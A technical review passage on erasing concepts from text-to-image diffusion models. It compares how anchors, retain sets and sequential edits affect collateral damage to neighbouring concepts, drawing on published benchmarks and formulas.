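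A written list lets people see and change which terms are erased and which are kept. Xue and colleagues let experts correct the language model's lists over several rounds, and a publisher could move "fine art nude" from the terms to erase to the terms to keep. Nobody can review RealEra's random embeddings that way. A list still can't handle cases that depend on how the picture is used, which is the problem ABCDE addresses.

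Whether a borderline picture counts as Mickey Mouse is partly a legal question. Copyright law has its own rules for when a picture infringes a character, and a court in China has held an image service liable for generating the superhero Ultraman. CRCE applies a looser test, using a vision-language model to judge whether the image "has the same concept" as the character. A publisher worried about copyright would need someone who knows the law to review borderline pictures, such as a generic cartoon mouse in white gloves.

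## Where the concept ends: neighbours, anchors and what to protect

A publisher who has decided what counts as Mickey Mouse also has to keep the edit from affecting other concepts, such as Donald Duck, Bugs Bunny and real mice. The retain set and the anchor control this. Early methods mostly used an empty prompt or "a photo" as the anchor for every target, and often retained nothing else.

### Protecting whatever the edit harms most

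In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) tested how well that choice works. They erased nudity from one model and garbage trucks from another, generated 200 images for each of various other concepts, and measured how far the CLIP scores fell. Erasing nudity did the most harm to "naked", "men", "women" and "person", while erasing garbage trucks harmed boats, cars and buses. "A photo" and the empty prompt hardly changed in either model, so a loss that holds them steady protects very little.

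Their method, adversarial preservation or AP, therefore chooses what to protect afresh at every training step. Write $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ for the noise prediction with prompt $c$, leaving out the noisy image and the time step. With $c^*$ for the anchor and $R$ for a list of candidate words, AP solves

$$\min_\theta\max_{r\in R}\Big[\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c^*)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\|^2\Big].$$

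The first term erases the target and doesn't depend on $r$. The second is the usual retain loss, applied to whichever word the edit has disturbed most so far. Each step looks for that word and then updates the weights.

AP looks for a harmless word to which the model responds differently after the edit, so it finds places where the edit changed too much. AdvUnlearn searches for residual embeddings, which are places where the edit changed too little. A loop could run both searches, but AP alone does not look for residual embeddings.

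AP searches over a list of words because, when Bui and colleagues let the search move freely through the embedding space, it soon settled on embeddings that produced only a background in the object's colour. AP gives each listed word a weight and uses Gumbel-Softmax, which lets gradient descent adjust the weights while keeping the result close to a single word. The list comes from 3,000 common English words, narrowed to the 100 whose embeddings are closest to the target's, or 50 for nudity.

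In the main test, AP erased five of the ten object classes at once. A classifier then recognised the other five in 55.2% of images, compared with 78.0% before editing, 41.2% after ESD and 23.4% after UCE. It recognised the erased classes in 1.4% of AP's images. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet flagged 3.6% of AP's images at a low confidence threshold, compared with 5.3% for ESD and 6.9% for UCE, so protecting other concepts didn't weaken the erasure of nudity.

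The weak part of AP is its shortlist, which it narrows by similarity in the embedding space, even though Bui and colleagues themselves show that this similarity is a poor guide to harm. Of the concepts they compared, only "naked" was closer to "nudity" than the empty prompt, yet the empty prompt was harmed least. The candidates for garbage trucks include "divorce" and "yeah", and during training the protected word changed from "truck" to "title", then "morning", then "great". Bui and colleagues note that the images from these words change smoothly, so the search may be following something visual that the words don't describe. Even so, a retain set consisting of the word "great" would be hard to review.

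The lists also contain words that belong to the target. The nudity list includes "naked", "sexual" and "breast", and the church list begins with "church". Nothing in the objective steers the search away from these words. Erasing nudity changes "naked" more than most other concepts, as it should, so a search for concepts that change a lot is likely to select it.

### A map of the damage

The same group then studied which concepts suffer when another is erased. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, chose 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased the classes one at a time, with an empty prompt as the anchor, and generated 500 images of each class from every edited model. If $G_0(j)$ is the share of the original model's images of class $j$ that have $j$ among a classifier's top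 five guesses, and $G_i(j)$ is the same share after erasing class $i$, the damage is

$$\Delta(i,j)=G_0(j)-G_i(j).$$

The damage was mostly limited to similar classes. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model much worse at generating the other four dogs and left most other classes intact. Erasing one class could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. The exceptions were bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) and oboes, which got worse whichever concept was erased, even Taylor Swift. The original model was already poor at generating both, and the classifier recognised only about 60% to 80% of its images of them. The pattern was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with projectors in place of oboes.

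How local the damage appears depends partly on the measure. An image counts as a success if the right class is anywhere in the classifier's top five, so mild damage isn't counted. The classifier's confidence scores did reveal weak effects on more distant concepts. Bui and colleagues also used the classifier to decide which concepts were close, choosing the English springer's neighbours from the breeds it often listed for pictures of springers. A dog breeder or a trademark lawyer may judge closeness differently.

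The finding about oboes matters in practice because rare subjects that the model has learned only weakly are the easiest to lose and the least likely to be on a retain list.

### What the anchor changes

In a second experiment, the researchers erased one class from each of the five groups, using seven anchors. A synonym did the least harm but left the target largely in place. Unrelated concepts did about as much harm as the empty prompt. A close relative gave the best preservation in all five groups, for example a Clumber spaniel in place of an English springer, or a moving van in place of a garbage truck.

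The UCE formula helps explain this. In its simplest case, the edit shifts every output along $W^{\text{old}}(c^*-c)$, in proportion to the embedding's overlap with the target $c$. Overlap determines which concepts the edit affects, and the anchor $c^*$ determines how far and in which direction they move. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, the matrix starts as the identity, $\lambda_2$ is zero, and a neighbour has a similarity of 0.8 to the target.

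| Similarity of anchor to target | Distance the target moves | Distance the neighbour moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (near-synonym) | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 (close relative) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.41 | 1.13 |

A more distant anchor moves both the target and its neighbours further. This agrees with another of the group's findings, that the damage stayed local whichever anchor they used. The anchor determines how far concepts move, but their overlap with the target determines which ones move, so the claim that the anchor sets the reach of an erasure is only partly right.

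In this simple model the neighbour always moves 0.8 times as far as the target, so no anchor gives a better trade-off between moving the target and sparing the neighbour. The measured advantage of close relatives must therefore come from something else, most likely the direction of the move. An English setter pushed towards a Clumber spaniel is still a dog with long ears, and a classifier may well keep recognising it, whereas the same push towards an empty prompt removes what makes it a dog.

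The group's method, Adaptive Guided Erasure or AGE, searches for a good anchor during training. It uses one concept $a$ both as the anchor and as the thing to retain:

$$\min_\theta\max_{a}\Big[\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(a)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\|^2\Big].$$

Making the first term large rules out synonyms, because the model responds to them much as it does to the target. Making the second term large favours concepts that the edit disturbs, and the map suggests that these are neighbours. The anchor can also be a mixture of several words.

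At the start of training, however, the edited model is identical to the original, so the second term is zero for every candidate and the search favours whichever looks least like the target. The shortlist probably keeps the anchor near the target, since AGE, like AP, considers only the 100 candidates closest to the target's name.

AGE preserves far more than AP. After AGE erased five classes at once, the classifier recognised the other five in 73.6% of images, close to the original 78.0%, and it recognised the erased classes in 1.9%. For nudity, the two methods are about equal. AP has fewer nudity detections at the lowest confidence threshold (3.6% of images against 5.1%), and AGE has slightly fewer at the others.

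Using the parent category as the anchor, so that an English springer becomes simply a dog, still harmed the other breeds in the group's tests and erased some targets less thoroughly. A parent category also includes the target, so the prompt "a cartoon" can produce Mickey Mouse. Researchers continue to use such anchors. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) has a language model pick the immediate parent, and uses a distinct member of the same category only when no clear parent exists. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) anchors Mickey Mouse to "cartoon" and Grumpy Cat to "cat".

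### Five kinds of anchor

*Beyond Fixed Anchors* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared anchors more systematically. (This is not the Zhang who developed AdvUnlearn.) A 2026 revision used SPEED, a closed-form edit in the same family as UCE, to erase ten targets, including cats, Pikachu, knives and the Eiffel Tower. Each target had two anchors of each kind and six siblings. For cats, the anchors included "kitten" (a near-synonym), "lynx" (a lookalike), "animal" (a generic prompt) and "chair" (an unrelated concept), and the siblings included "wolf" and "rabbit".

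| Anchor | Fall in response to target (%) | Fall for neighbours (%) | Fall for unrelated concepts (%) | Target's fall divided by neighbours' fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Lookalike | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Generic or empty | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Sibling | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated | 25.3 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

These falls look small because they seem to be changes in CLIP score, which stays fairly high even for an unrelated picture. In the paper's main test, the score for cats had fallen by only 24% when CLIP no longer recognised any cats.

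The results at the two ends of the table match the formula's predictions. Anchors close to the target leave most of it in place, while unrelated anchors remove the most but harm neighbours about twice as much as siblings do. Siblings erase the most per unit of harm. They also erase more than generic anchors and harm neighbours less, though the difference in harm is only 0.3 points, averaged over ten targets.

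Zhang and colleagues call the best anchors sibling exclusive concepts. Such an anchor must share a parent category with the target, and its defining features must rule out the target's. "Dog" qualifies as an anchor for "cat" because both are pets and nothing can be a dog and a cat at once. "Kitten" and "animal" fail the second condition, because a kitten is a cat and an animal may be one.

Some targets are much more sensitive to the choice of anchor than others. With an empty prompt as the anchor, SPEED left cats recognisable in 85% of images but pigs in only 1.5%. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues copied edited cross-attention layers into the original model one at a time and measured how much each contributed to the erasure. Concepts whose erasure was spread over many layers tended to have more anchors that failed. The correlations were moderate (about 0.3 to 0.4), so the spread explains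 only part of the difference.

### How SELECT picks an anchor and a retain set

Their method, SELECT, needs no images of its own to make the choice. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek, lists siblings of the target.
2. BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, scores how strongly each candidate evokes the target's typical associations. SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.
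3. SELECT puts each remaining candidate into sentences about the target and measures how natural the results are. The most natural one becomes the anchor.
4. The next best candidates join the retain set. In the tests on objects there were five of them.

The second step deals with associations that could bring the target back. After an edit has erased blood, a prompt with the words "red", "wound" and "stain" may still produce bloodstains, and an anchor with the same associations makes that more likely. BERT completes sentences such as "A key visual cue of blood is ...", and $S(x)$ is the average probability it gives to the target's strongest associations when $x$ is the subject. The score for anchor $a$ and target $c$ is then

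$$U(a,c)=\frac{S(a)}{S(c)}.$$

For the third step, SELECT uses perplexity (PPL), a measure of how surprising a language model finds a sentence. With $p$ for a sentence about the target and $p^a$ for the same sentence with the anchor swapped in, the coherence score averages

$$\frac{\text{PPL}(p)}{\text{PPL}(p^a)}$$

over the sentences. A high value means that the anchor fits wherever the target did. "A dog asleep on the sofa" reads as naturally as the same sentence about a cat, so the rest of the picture can stay as it was.

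SELECT chose "dog" as the anchor for cats, "excavator" for garbage trucks and "pumpkin" for watermelons. It took an average of four seconds per target, according to the first version of the paper. The trade-off for this speed is that the ranking relies entirely on text, so none of the four steps checks whether the image model draws the anchor as something clearly different from the target.

### A score with a ceiling on erasure

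To compare anchors, Zhang and colleagues devised a score that stops rewarding erasure beyond a certain point. Let $A_e$, $A_b$ and $A_s$ be the shares of images in which CLIP recognises the erased target, its neighbours and unrelated concepts. Suppression and damage are

$$S=1-A_e,\qquad D=(1-A_b)+(1-A_s).$$

If $S_{\max}$ is the best suppression among the anchors under comparison, the threshold and the score are

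$$\tau=\max(0.05,\;0.8\,S_{\max}),\qquad \text{BCTS}=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau},1\right)(1-D).$$

An anchor that achieves at least 80% of the best suppression gets full marks for erasure, and only damage separates it from the others. Here are two invented anchors, for which $S_{\max}=0.98$ and $\tau=0.784$:

| | Distant anchor | Sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognised | 2% | 18% |
| Neighbours recognised | 80% | 92% |
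| Unrelated concepts recognised | 95% | 98% |
| Suppression $S$ | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Damage $D$ | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| $S/\tau$, capped at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BCTS | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The sibling scores much higher, although it leaves the target in nine times as many images. Multiplying $S$ by $1-D$ would give both a score of about 0.74. The ceiling makes sense for garbage trucks, where an occasional failure matters little, but a publisher would hardly regard 18% and 2% as equally good for sexual images.

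The threshold is also relative to the best anchor in the comparison. If that anchor left the target in 70% of images, another that left it in 76% would still get full marks, so the score can rank anchors but can't show whether an erasure is good enough. It also counts every failure as damage, including those of the unedited model. CLIP recognised the neighbours of motorcycles in only 89.6% of images before any edit, so every anchor loses about ten points from the start.

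### What SELECT achieves

The main test covered nine targets, with 200 images per prompt. Before editing, CLIP recognised the target in 98.3% of images. The table gives averages after SPEED erased each target with three different anchors.

| | Empty prompt | "Ground" | SELECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognised (%) | 45.9 | 35.6 | 0.5 |
| Synonyms recognised (%) | 49.5 | 44.1 | 7.6 |
| Neighbours recognised (%) | 91.4 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
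| Unrelated concepts recognised (%) | 94.6 | 94.6 | 97.0 |
| BCTS | 51.9 | 62.4 | 89.5 |

Almost all of the gain is in erasure. Neighbours improve by only about one point, even though SELECT's edits included neighbours in the retain set while the other two protected random concepts. The test neighbours also came from a language model, so some may have been on SELECT's own retain list.

Grading with CLIP probably favours SELECT as well. CLIP picks the best match from a list of names, so a cat that has turned into a dog counts as fully erased, while a blurred animal that still looks slightly more like a cat than anything else on the list counts as a cat. This can't explain the whole difference, because the CLIP score for cats fell from 27.7 to 21.0 with SELECT and hardly changed with the empty prompt.

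When 100 celebrities were erased with SPEED, recognition of the erased faces was 24.2% with "a person" as the fixed anchor and 12.7% with SELECT. With MACE, the fixed anchor had already reduced recognition to 2.5%. SELECT lowered it to 1.6%, but also lowered recognition of the retained celebrities from 79.0% to 76.9%. SELECT's retain step was switched off in these tests because a sibling of one target was often another target. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since SELECT sets each target's boundary independently of the others.

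For nudity, the anchors were "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and a gardener planting flowers in a park. With these anchors, SPEED reduced NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts to 15, compared with 75 when the anchor was "a person wearing clothes" and 647 in the unedited model. But general image quality got worse, with FID rising from 25.8 to 31.6 and the CLIP score falling from 30.3 to 28.3, so better anchors did not remove the trade-off between erasing the concept and preserving image quality.

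Some anchors raise problems that accuracy figures would not show. SELECT replaces Spider-Man with Batman, who is also copyrighted, so a publisher worried about copyright would risk a different claim. For celebrities, the anchors are other real people. If the edit works as intended, a request for one person's face produces the face of someone else who never agreed to this. The published list names the actor Lupita Nyong'o more than a dozen times.

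How much the anchor matters also depends on the editing method. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* tests erasure on five everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats. The erased class remained recognisable in 7.4% of images with an empty anchor, 6.2% with a random one and 4.6% with a chosen one, and accuracy on other classes varied by less than a point. When the same method erased 100 celebrities, the unrelated anchor "car" preserved other celebrities better than the empty prompt did (94.7% against 91.6%), with almost the same erasure. SPEED's failure on cats with an empty prompt may therefore be due as much to SPEED as to the empty prompt.

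### GrOCE: cutting a cluster out of a graph

Han, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GrOCE*, look for the edge of a concept without choosing an anchor at all. They build a graph in which every token in the vocabulary is a node, and link two tokens when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.3 and rises in crowded parts of the space. To find what belongs to "bear", GrOCE places all the weight on that node and lets it spread along the links like heat through metal:

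$$h=e^{-tL}v.$$

Here $v$ marks the starting node, $L$ is the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links, and $t$ controls how far the weight spreads. The cluster to erase consists of the eight tokens with the most weight among those at most two links from the starting node. For "bear", it includes "grizzly" and "panda".

GrOCE then edits the prompt's embedding before it reaches the image model. From each piece of the prompt $p$ it subtracts part of what lies along the cluster's unit vectors $e_v$:

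$$p_{\text{new}}=p-\sum_v\alpha_v\,(p^Te_v)\,e_v .$$

The weights $\alpha_v$ are largest for the cluster tokens nearest to $p$ in the graph. Because they add up to 1, the subtraction removes less than a full projection would. If the eight vectors were at right angles to one another and equally near, each component would shrink by only an eighth. The method must therefore rely on the vectors overlapping, or on one of them having nearly all the weight.

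After GrOCE erased Snoopy, the FID between old and new pictures of Mickey Mouse was exactly 0, meaning the pictures were identical, compared with 5.12 for AdaVD. Snoopy's own CLIP score was lower than with any other method tested. GrOCE is meant to leave a prompt alone if it doesn't contain the target, so the FID of 0 shows that the method correctly ignored "Mickey". The result doesn't show what happens to Mickey in a prompt that also mentions Snoopy, when the subtraction does take place. As with other edits made during generation, a user with the code can remove GrOCE.

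The graph has the same weakness as the distances it is built from. Xue and colleagues found "puppy" and "cat" equally far from "dog" in CLIP's space, so a cluster built from such distances cannot include one and exclude the other. Han and colleagues report that accuracy falls when the cluster includes more tokens or extends further across the graph. The publisher should decide whether erasing bears also erases pandas, but in GrOCE the outcome depends on a similarity threshold and the number eight.

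### Lists, language models and rare concepts

AP, AGE and SELECT can only protect or choose concepts on their candidate lists. Bui and colleagues measured the effect of the list by running AGE with four different ones. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the erased and other classes when AGE erased five objects at once.

| Candidate list | Erased, top guess (%) | Erased, top five guesses (%) | Others, top guess (%) |
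|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 2.9 | 6.5 | 80.8 |
| 3,000 common English words | 6.5 | 12.3 | 66.9 |
| CLIP's vocabulary | 6.6 | 15.0 | 70.0 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 16.4 | 58.2 | 80.9 |

ChatGPT had to name 100 things that resemble the target without being it. For churches, the search then settled on "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and the model went on drawing something very like a church, because "chapel" is nearly a synonym for "church" in the image model. The ImageNet list did best overall, but it had an advantage because the classifier that graded the images uses the same 1,000 names. The list may well have contained the classes whose preservation the test measured.

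A handwritten list has a similar problem. When the group erased all 25 classes together, they tested 75 others, a third of them chosen for their similarity to the erased ones. With a short list of related words such as "dog" and "car", the classifier recognised these 75 classes in 73.5% of images, compared with 57.1% with the common English words. But the classifier still had the right answer among its top five guesses for 74.8% of the images of supposedly erased buildings.

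Language models don't identify siblings consistently either. In the experiment with five kinds of anchor, the dachshund is listed as a lookalike for the corgi, and lookalikes scored below siblings. In the main test, SELECT chose the dachshund as the corgi's sibling and anchor. The cat's siblings in the five-anchor experiment included an elephant and a giraffe, which share little with a cat beyond being animals. The limits of the category are a matter of judgement, and the prompt given to the language model sets them without anyone looking at a picture.

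Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, look for neighbours among Wikipedia titles instead of asking a language model. Their method, NLCE, takes the titles closest to the target in an embedding space, drops abstract terms and rarely visited pages, and ranks the rest by visual similarity according to CLIP. This checks the list against images, which SELECT does not do. But the popularity filter removes obscure subjects, and the oboes and bell cotes in AGE's map suggest that these most need protection.

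### Protecting what the neighbour shares with the target

Even a correct list of neighbours can undermine an erasure, because neighbours share features with the target. After AP erased nudity, fewer breasts and genitals remained than with the other methods, but more feet did. Bui and colleagues attribute this to the words that AP protects. In CLIP's space, "person" is closer to "feet" (0.57) than to "female breast" (0.49), so protecting "person" helps to keep feet. Keeping feet is harmless, but the same mechanism would keep any feature that the protected word shares with the target, including features the erasure is meant to remove.

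In Shi and colleagues' method this happens by design. With $P_F$ for a weighted projection onto the target's directions and $P_N$ for one onto the neighbours', NLCE multiplies the keys and values by

$$(I-\beta P_F)+\gamma P_N P_F .$$

The bracket removes the target. The last term restores the part of the target that also lies in the neighbours' space. In the two-dimensional example used for PARSE, with $\beta=\gamma=1$, the result is exactly the same as PARSE's, and the target becomes a weaker copy of its neighbour.

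In two further steps, NLCE reduces attention to the target in the regions of the image where traces persist, then sets the features there to zero. After all three steps, a classifier still recognised the Chesapeake Bay retriever in 16% of images and the camellia in 12%, but it recognised two other targets, the bluetick hound and a kind of sea holly, in none. Retrievers look alike, so some of the 16% may be other retrievers that the classifier mislabelled. That distinction hardly matters for a breed of dog, but if the target were a living artist and the protected neighbours were the artist's imitators, someone who knows the artist's work would have to check the images.

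## What else is lost

A well-chosen anchor and retain set limit collateral removal, but a publisher still has to find out what else an edit damaged. According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), early evaluations often relied on a few direct prompts for the target and a coarse quality score on generic prompts. Newer benchmarks also test neighbouring concepts and prompts that combine several things, which reveals losses that older evaluations did not detect.

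### Neighbouring objects and styles

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the one on PARSE, builds a benchmark from 79 everyday objects. Each object has 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", covering every combination of at most one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. There are 5,056 prompts in all. If "car" is erased, its 64 prompts should no longer produce a car, and the other 4,992 should work as before.

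The group edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods and made four images per prompt. They then used CLIP and three vision-language models to check what the images contained. The table gives the results from CLIP, which closely match those from the other three models. The SPM method attaches very small adapters to the image model.

| | Erased object and its variants found (%) | Everything else found (%) |
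|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 |

Every method lost at least 25 points on "everything else", even though most of it is nothing like the target. The losses were largest for concepts close to the target. For example, erasing "cup" with UCE, RECE, MACE or SPM reduced recognition of cups from 92% to below 10%, and of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

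These losses are far larger than in older tests. When Gandikota and colleagues erased one object class with UCE, accuracy on the other classes rose slightly. Odd prompts such as "large blue wooden broccoli" may be harder for an edited model than ordinary ones, but the unedited model succeeded on them 92% of the time. Other studies, including AGE's map, support the finding that damage increases near the target, though the overall size of the loss needs confirmation.

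The edits also missed things they should have removed. After the group erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced one in 92% to 95% of images. Erasing "vehicle" can therefore leave bicycles intact, while erasing "cup" can damage images of wine glasses. Both results would be expected if edits follow overlap between embeddings rather than categories.

Erasing an object can also shift its adjective onto another object. When Saha and colleagues erased benches and used the prompt "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", the edited models often drew a wooden bird. Across all such prompts, the adjective ended up on the wrong object in 35% of the unedited model's images, 52% of UCE's and 61% of SPM's. Part of the increase may be hard to avoid, because "wooden" is still in the prompt and no longer has a bench to describe. Size words ended up on the wrong object most often, but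 they are also the hardest to judge, since a donut may look large only because there is no couch beside it.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, sorted neighbours by their relation to the target. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has over 100 concepts, each with at least ten prompts and ten images per prompt. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the neighbour after each of five methods had erased the target.

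| Erased concept and neighbour | Unedited | UCE | ESD | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes (cat, tiger) | 85.0 | 82.7 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Similar artists (Van Gogh, Cézanne) | 69.0 | 61.0 | 40.3 | 49.2 | 27.4 | 22.8 |
| Common pairs (sun, moon) | 88.5 | 86.1 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 57.5 |

The damage was greatest for artists, where Receler lost two thirds of the similar ones. With close relatives such as goldfish and guppies, Receler also cut recognition of the neighbour from 92.1% to 36.7%. UCE preserved neighbours best but left the erased object recognisable in 41.8% of images in the lookalike test, compared with 8.1% for Receler. Some of the damage may come from the choice of anchor, because the group used an empty prompt wherever a method needed an anchor, and anchors far from the target tend to harm neighbours more.

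Erasure can lower the quality of images that are still recognisable. Amara and colleagues scored images with a model trained on human ratings, which gives higher scores to images with fewer distortions. After UCE erased cats, the score for neighbouring animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4, much more than UCE's two-point average loss in recognition for lookalikes. Common faults included misaligned body parts, cropped subjects and blur. Eleven people from the group's own institution also compared pairs of images. They preferred the unedited model to UCE for quality and lack of distortion, but the two were closer to a tie on whether an image matched its label.

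Adding the neighbours to the retain set helped only partly. As the group added tigers, panthers and other cat-like animals, the images of these animals improved but stayed below their original quality, and cats began to reappear. Retaining unrelated things like houses and boats did not prevent the distortions. The evidence is a set of example images, but it agrees with the two-dimensional UCE example, where retaining the neighbour strengthened the response to the target.

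Erasing a concept together with its synonyms, such as "kitten" and "tabby" for cats, was a simple measure that improved the average distortion score for neighbouring concepts from 71.9 to 78.3. Erasing an unrelated concept instead of the synonyms made little difference, giving a score of 71.4.

### Combining objects, colours and positions

A model that no longer draws nudity should still be able to draw a green banana next to a brown dog. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this after removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods. The tests came from two existing benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, whose prompts combine objects with colours, shapes, textures, numbers and positions.

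They also tested prompts close to the target concept. ChatGPT rewrote 200 nudity-related I2P prompts to remove the nudity, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man". A question-answering model then scored how well the images matched the rewritten prompts. The table covers seven of the methods.

| | Nudity removed (%) | T2I-CompBench++, average | GenEval, both of two objects drawn (%) | Rewritten prompts | FID |
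|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 0.321 | 35.1 | 0.273 | 17.87 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.321 | 34.3 | 0.233 | 18.34 |
| UCE | 93.5 | 0.324 | 26.8 | 0.268 | 18.24 |
| Receler | 95.0 | 0.299 | 25.8 | 0.262 | 18.18 |
| ESD | 93.0 | 0.287 | 24.0 | 0.248 | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5 | 0.267 | 24.2 | 0.173 | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | 0.203 | 19.9 | 0.097 | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100 | 0.166 | 3.5 | 0.070 | 22.97 |

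AdvUnlearn was among the methods that best resisted attacks on prompts, but these results show damage that its FID does not reflect. It often left out the first object in a prompt, and its score on the rewritten prompts fell by almost two thirds, meaning it became much worse at drawing people who were not meant to be nude. SalUn often produced little more than a repetitive background, such as a brick wall.

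Small changes in a single category may be noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues report that UCE made the model 38.5% worse at placing objects on GenEval, but the unedited model was right only 3.3% of the time, and the percentages fit a fall from 13 correct images to 8, out of 400. On T2I-CompBench++, UCE and RECE appear to have improved the drawing of shapes by 16% and 19%, though nobody has suggested why removing nudity would help with shapes. The losses from AdvUnlearn and SalUn are far larger and appear in almost every category.

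The group concludes that strong erasure often damages composition, and the results for most of the methods fit this. ACE is an exception. It removed nudity in 99.5% of cases with no loss in the T2I-CompBench++ average, though its score on the rewritten prompts fell by 15%. The nudity test used ordinary prompts and no attacks, so ACE may not have removed nudity as thoroughly as AdvUnlearn did.

### How a good average hides the damage

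FID ignores prompts, so it would stay the same if every image were paired with the wrong caption. An image of a banana can be excellent even if it leaves out the dog that the prompt also asked for. AdvUnlearn's FID rose only from 17.87 to 18.48, which most papers would call well preserved, but that doesn't show whether its images still match their prompts.

The CLIP score compares each image with its prompt, but a loss on a few prompts barely changes the average. Suppose 300 of 30,000 captions mention a wine glass, and an edit lowers the score of those 300 images from 31 to 21. The overall average falls by only 0.1.

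The CLIP score's scale is also misleading, because a useless picture scores well above zero. EraseDiff, the most destructive method that Komaei Koma and colleagues tested, left a model that hardly ever drew two requested objects together. That model still scored 0.140 on neutral prompts, compared with 0.247 for the unedited model. AdvUnlearn scored 0.189, which is only 23% below the unedited model but more than half of the way down to EraseDiff's score.

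A publisher would therefore learn more from a few hundred prompts about neighbouring concepts, ordinary people and combinations of objects than from another 30,000 everyday captions. It needs to report the results for each group separately, alongside the unedited model's score.

### Erasing one concept after another

Requests for removal arrive over time, so a publisher may have to edit a model that already contains dozens of earlier edits. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* measures the effects of 100 successive edits. In the main test, each edit replaced one celebrity with "person" and started from the weights left by the previous edit. CEASE is the paper's method. FID and CLIP score are based on images generated from 1,000 everyday captions, and FID measures the distance from the unedited model's images.

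| After 100 edits | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.0 | 70.6 | 0 | 26.5 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 241.4 | 13.2 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 616.5 | 16.3 |
| ESD | 23.0 | 12.9 | 61.5 | 22.0 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 107.2 | 22.1 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 | 26.2 |

After a sequence of edits, UCE and RECE produced black images or noise for every kind of prompt, but UCE did little harm when it erased 100 artists in a single calculation. The settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but sequential edits would be expected to do more harm because nothing pulls the matrix back towards the original. The same is true of an erasure loop that runs for too many rounds.

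The mathematics of the build-up is fairly simple. For a target that consists of one token, each edit adds a matrix of the form $\Delta_i=\alpha_i\beta_i^T$. The product $\beta_i^Tx$ measures how strongly an embedding $x$ triggers the edit, and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the edit then pushes the output. After $N$ edits, the squared size of the total push is

$$\Big\|\sum_i\Delta_i x\Big\|^2=\sum_i\sum_j(\beta_i^Tx)(\alpha_i^T\alpha_j)(\beta_j^Tx).$$

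With 100 edits, 100 of these terms involve a single edit and 9,900 involve a pair. If the pushes are at right angles to one another, every pair contributes zero, and 100 pushes that each equal 1% of the output's length add up to 10% of that length. If they all point the same way, they add up to 100%.

The shared anchor makes this worse. A celebrity's embedding overlaps with that of "person", so every edit also changes the response to "person". The next edit uses that changed response as its target, so the changes compound. In the simplest UCE edit, with no retain set or penalties and all embeddings of length 1, if each celebrity has a similarity of 0.1 to "person" and the celebrities have nothing else in common, each edit multiplies the original part of the response to "person" by $1+0.1-0.1^2=1.09$. After 100 edits, that part is about 5,500 times its original strength. Retain sets and penalties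 slow this growth in practice, but the growth helps to explain why an erased celebrity can turn into noise rather than a generic portrait. When the researchers reran RECE with three rounds per celebrity, the calculation failed at the 61st celebrity because a matrix could no longer be inverted.

CEASE adds two constraints to SPEED. The first requires $\Delta_i c^*=0$, so that no edit changes the response to the anchor $c^*$. The second applies when CEASE detects interference, and removes from the new edit any component along the main directions of earlier edits. The first constraint alone reduced SPEED's FID from 107.2 to 48.6, and the second alone reduced it to 59.7. Together they reached 46.2, so holding the anchor fixed is enough to get most of the improvement. Each edit takes about 13 seconds.

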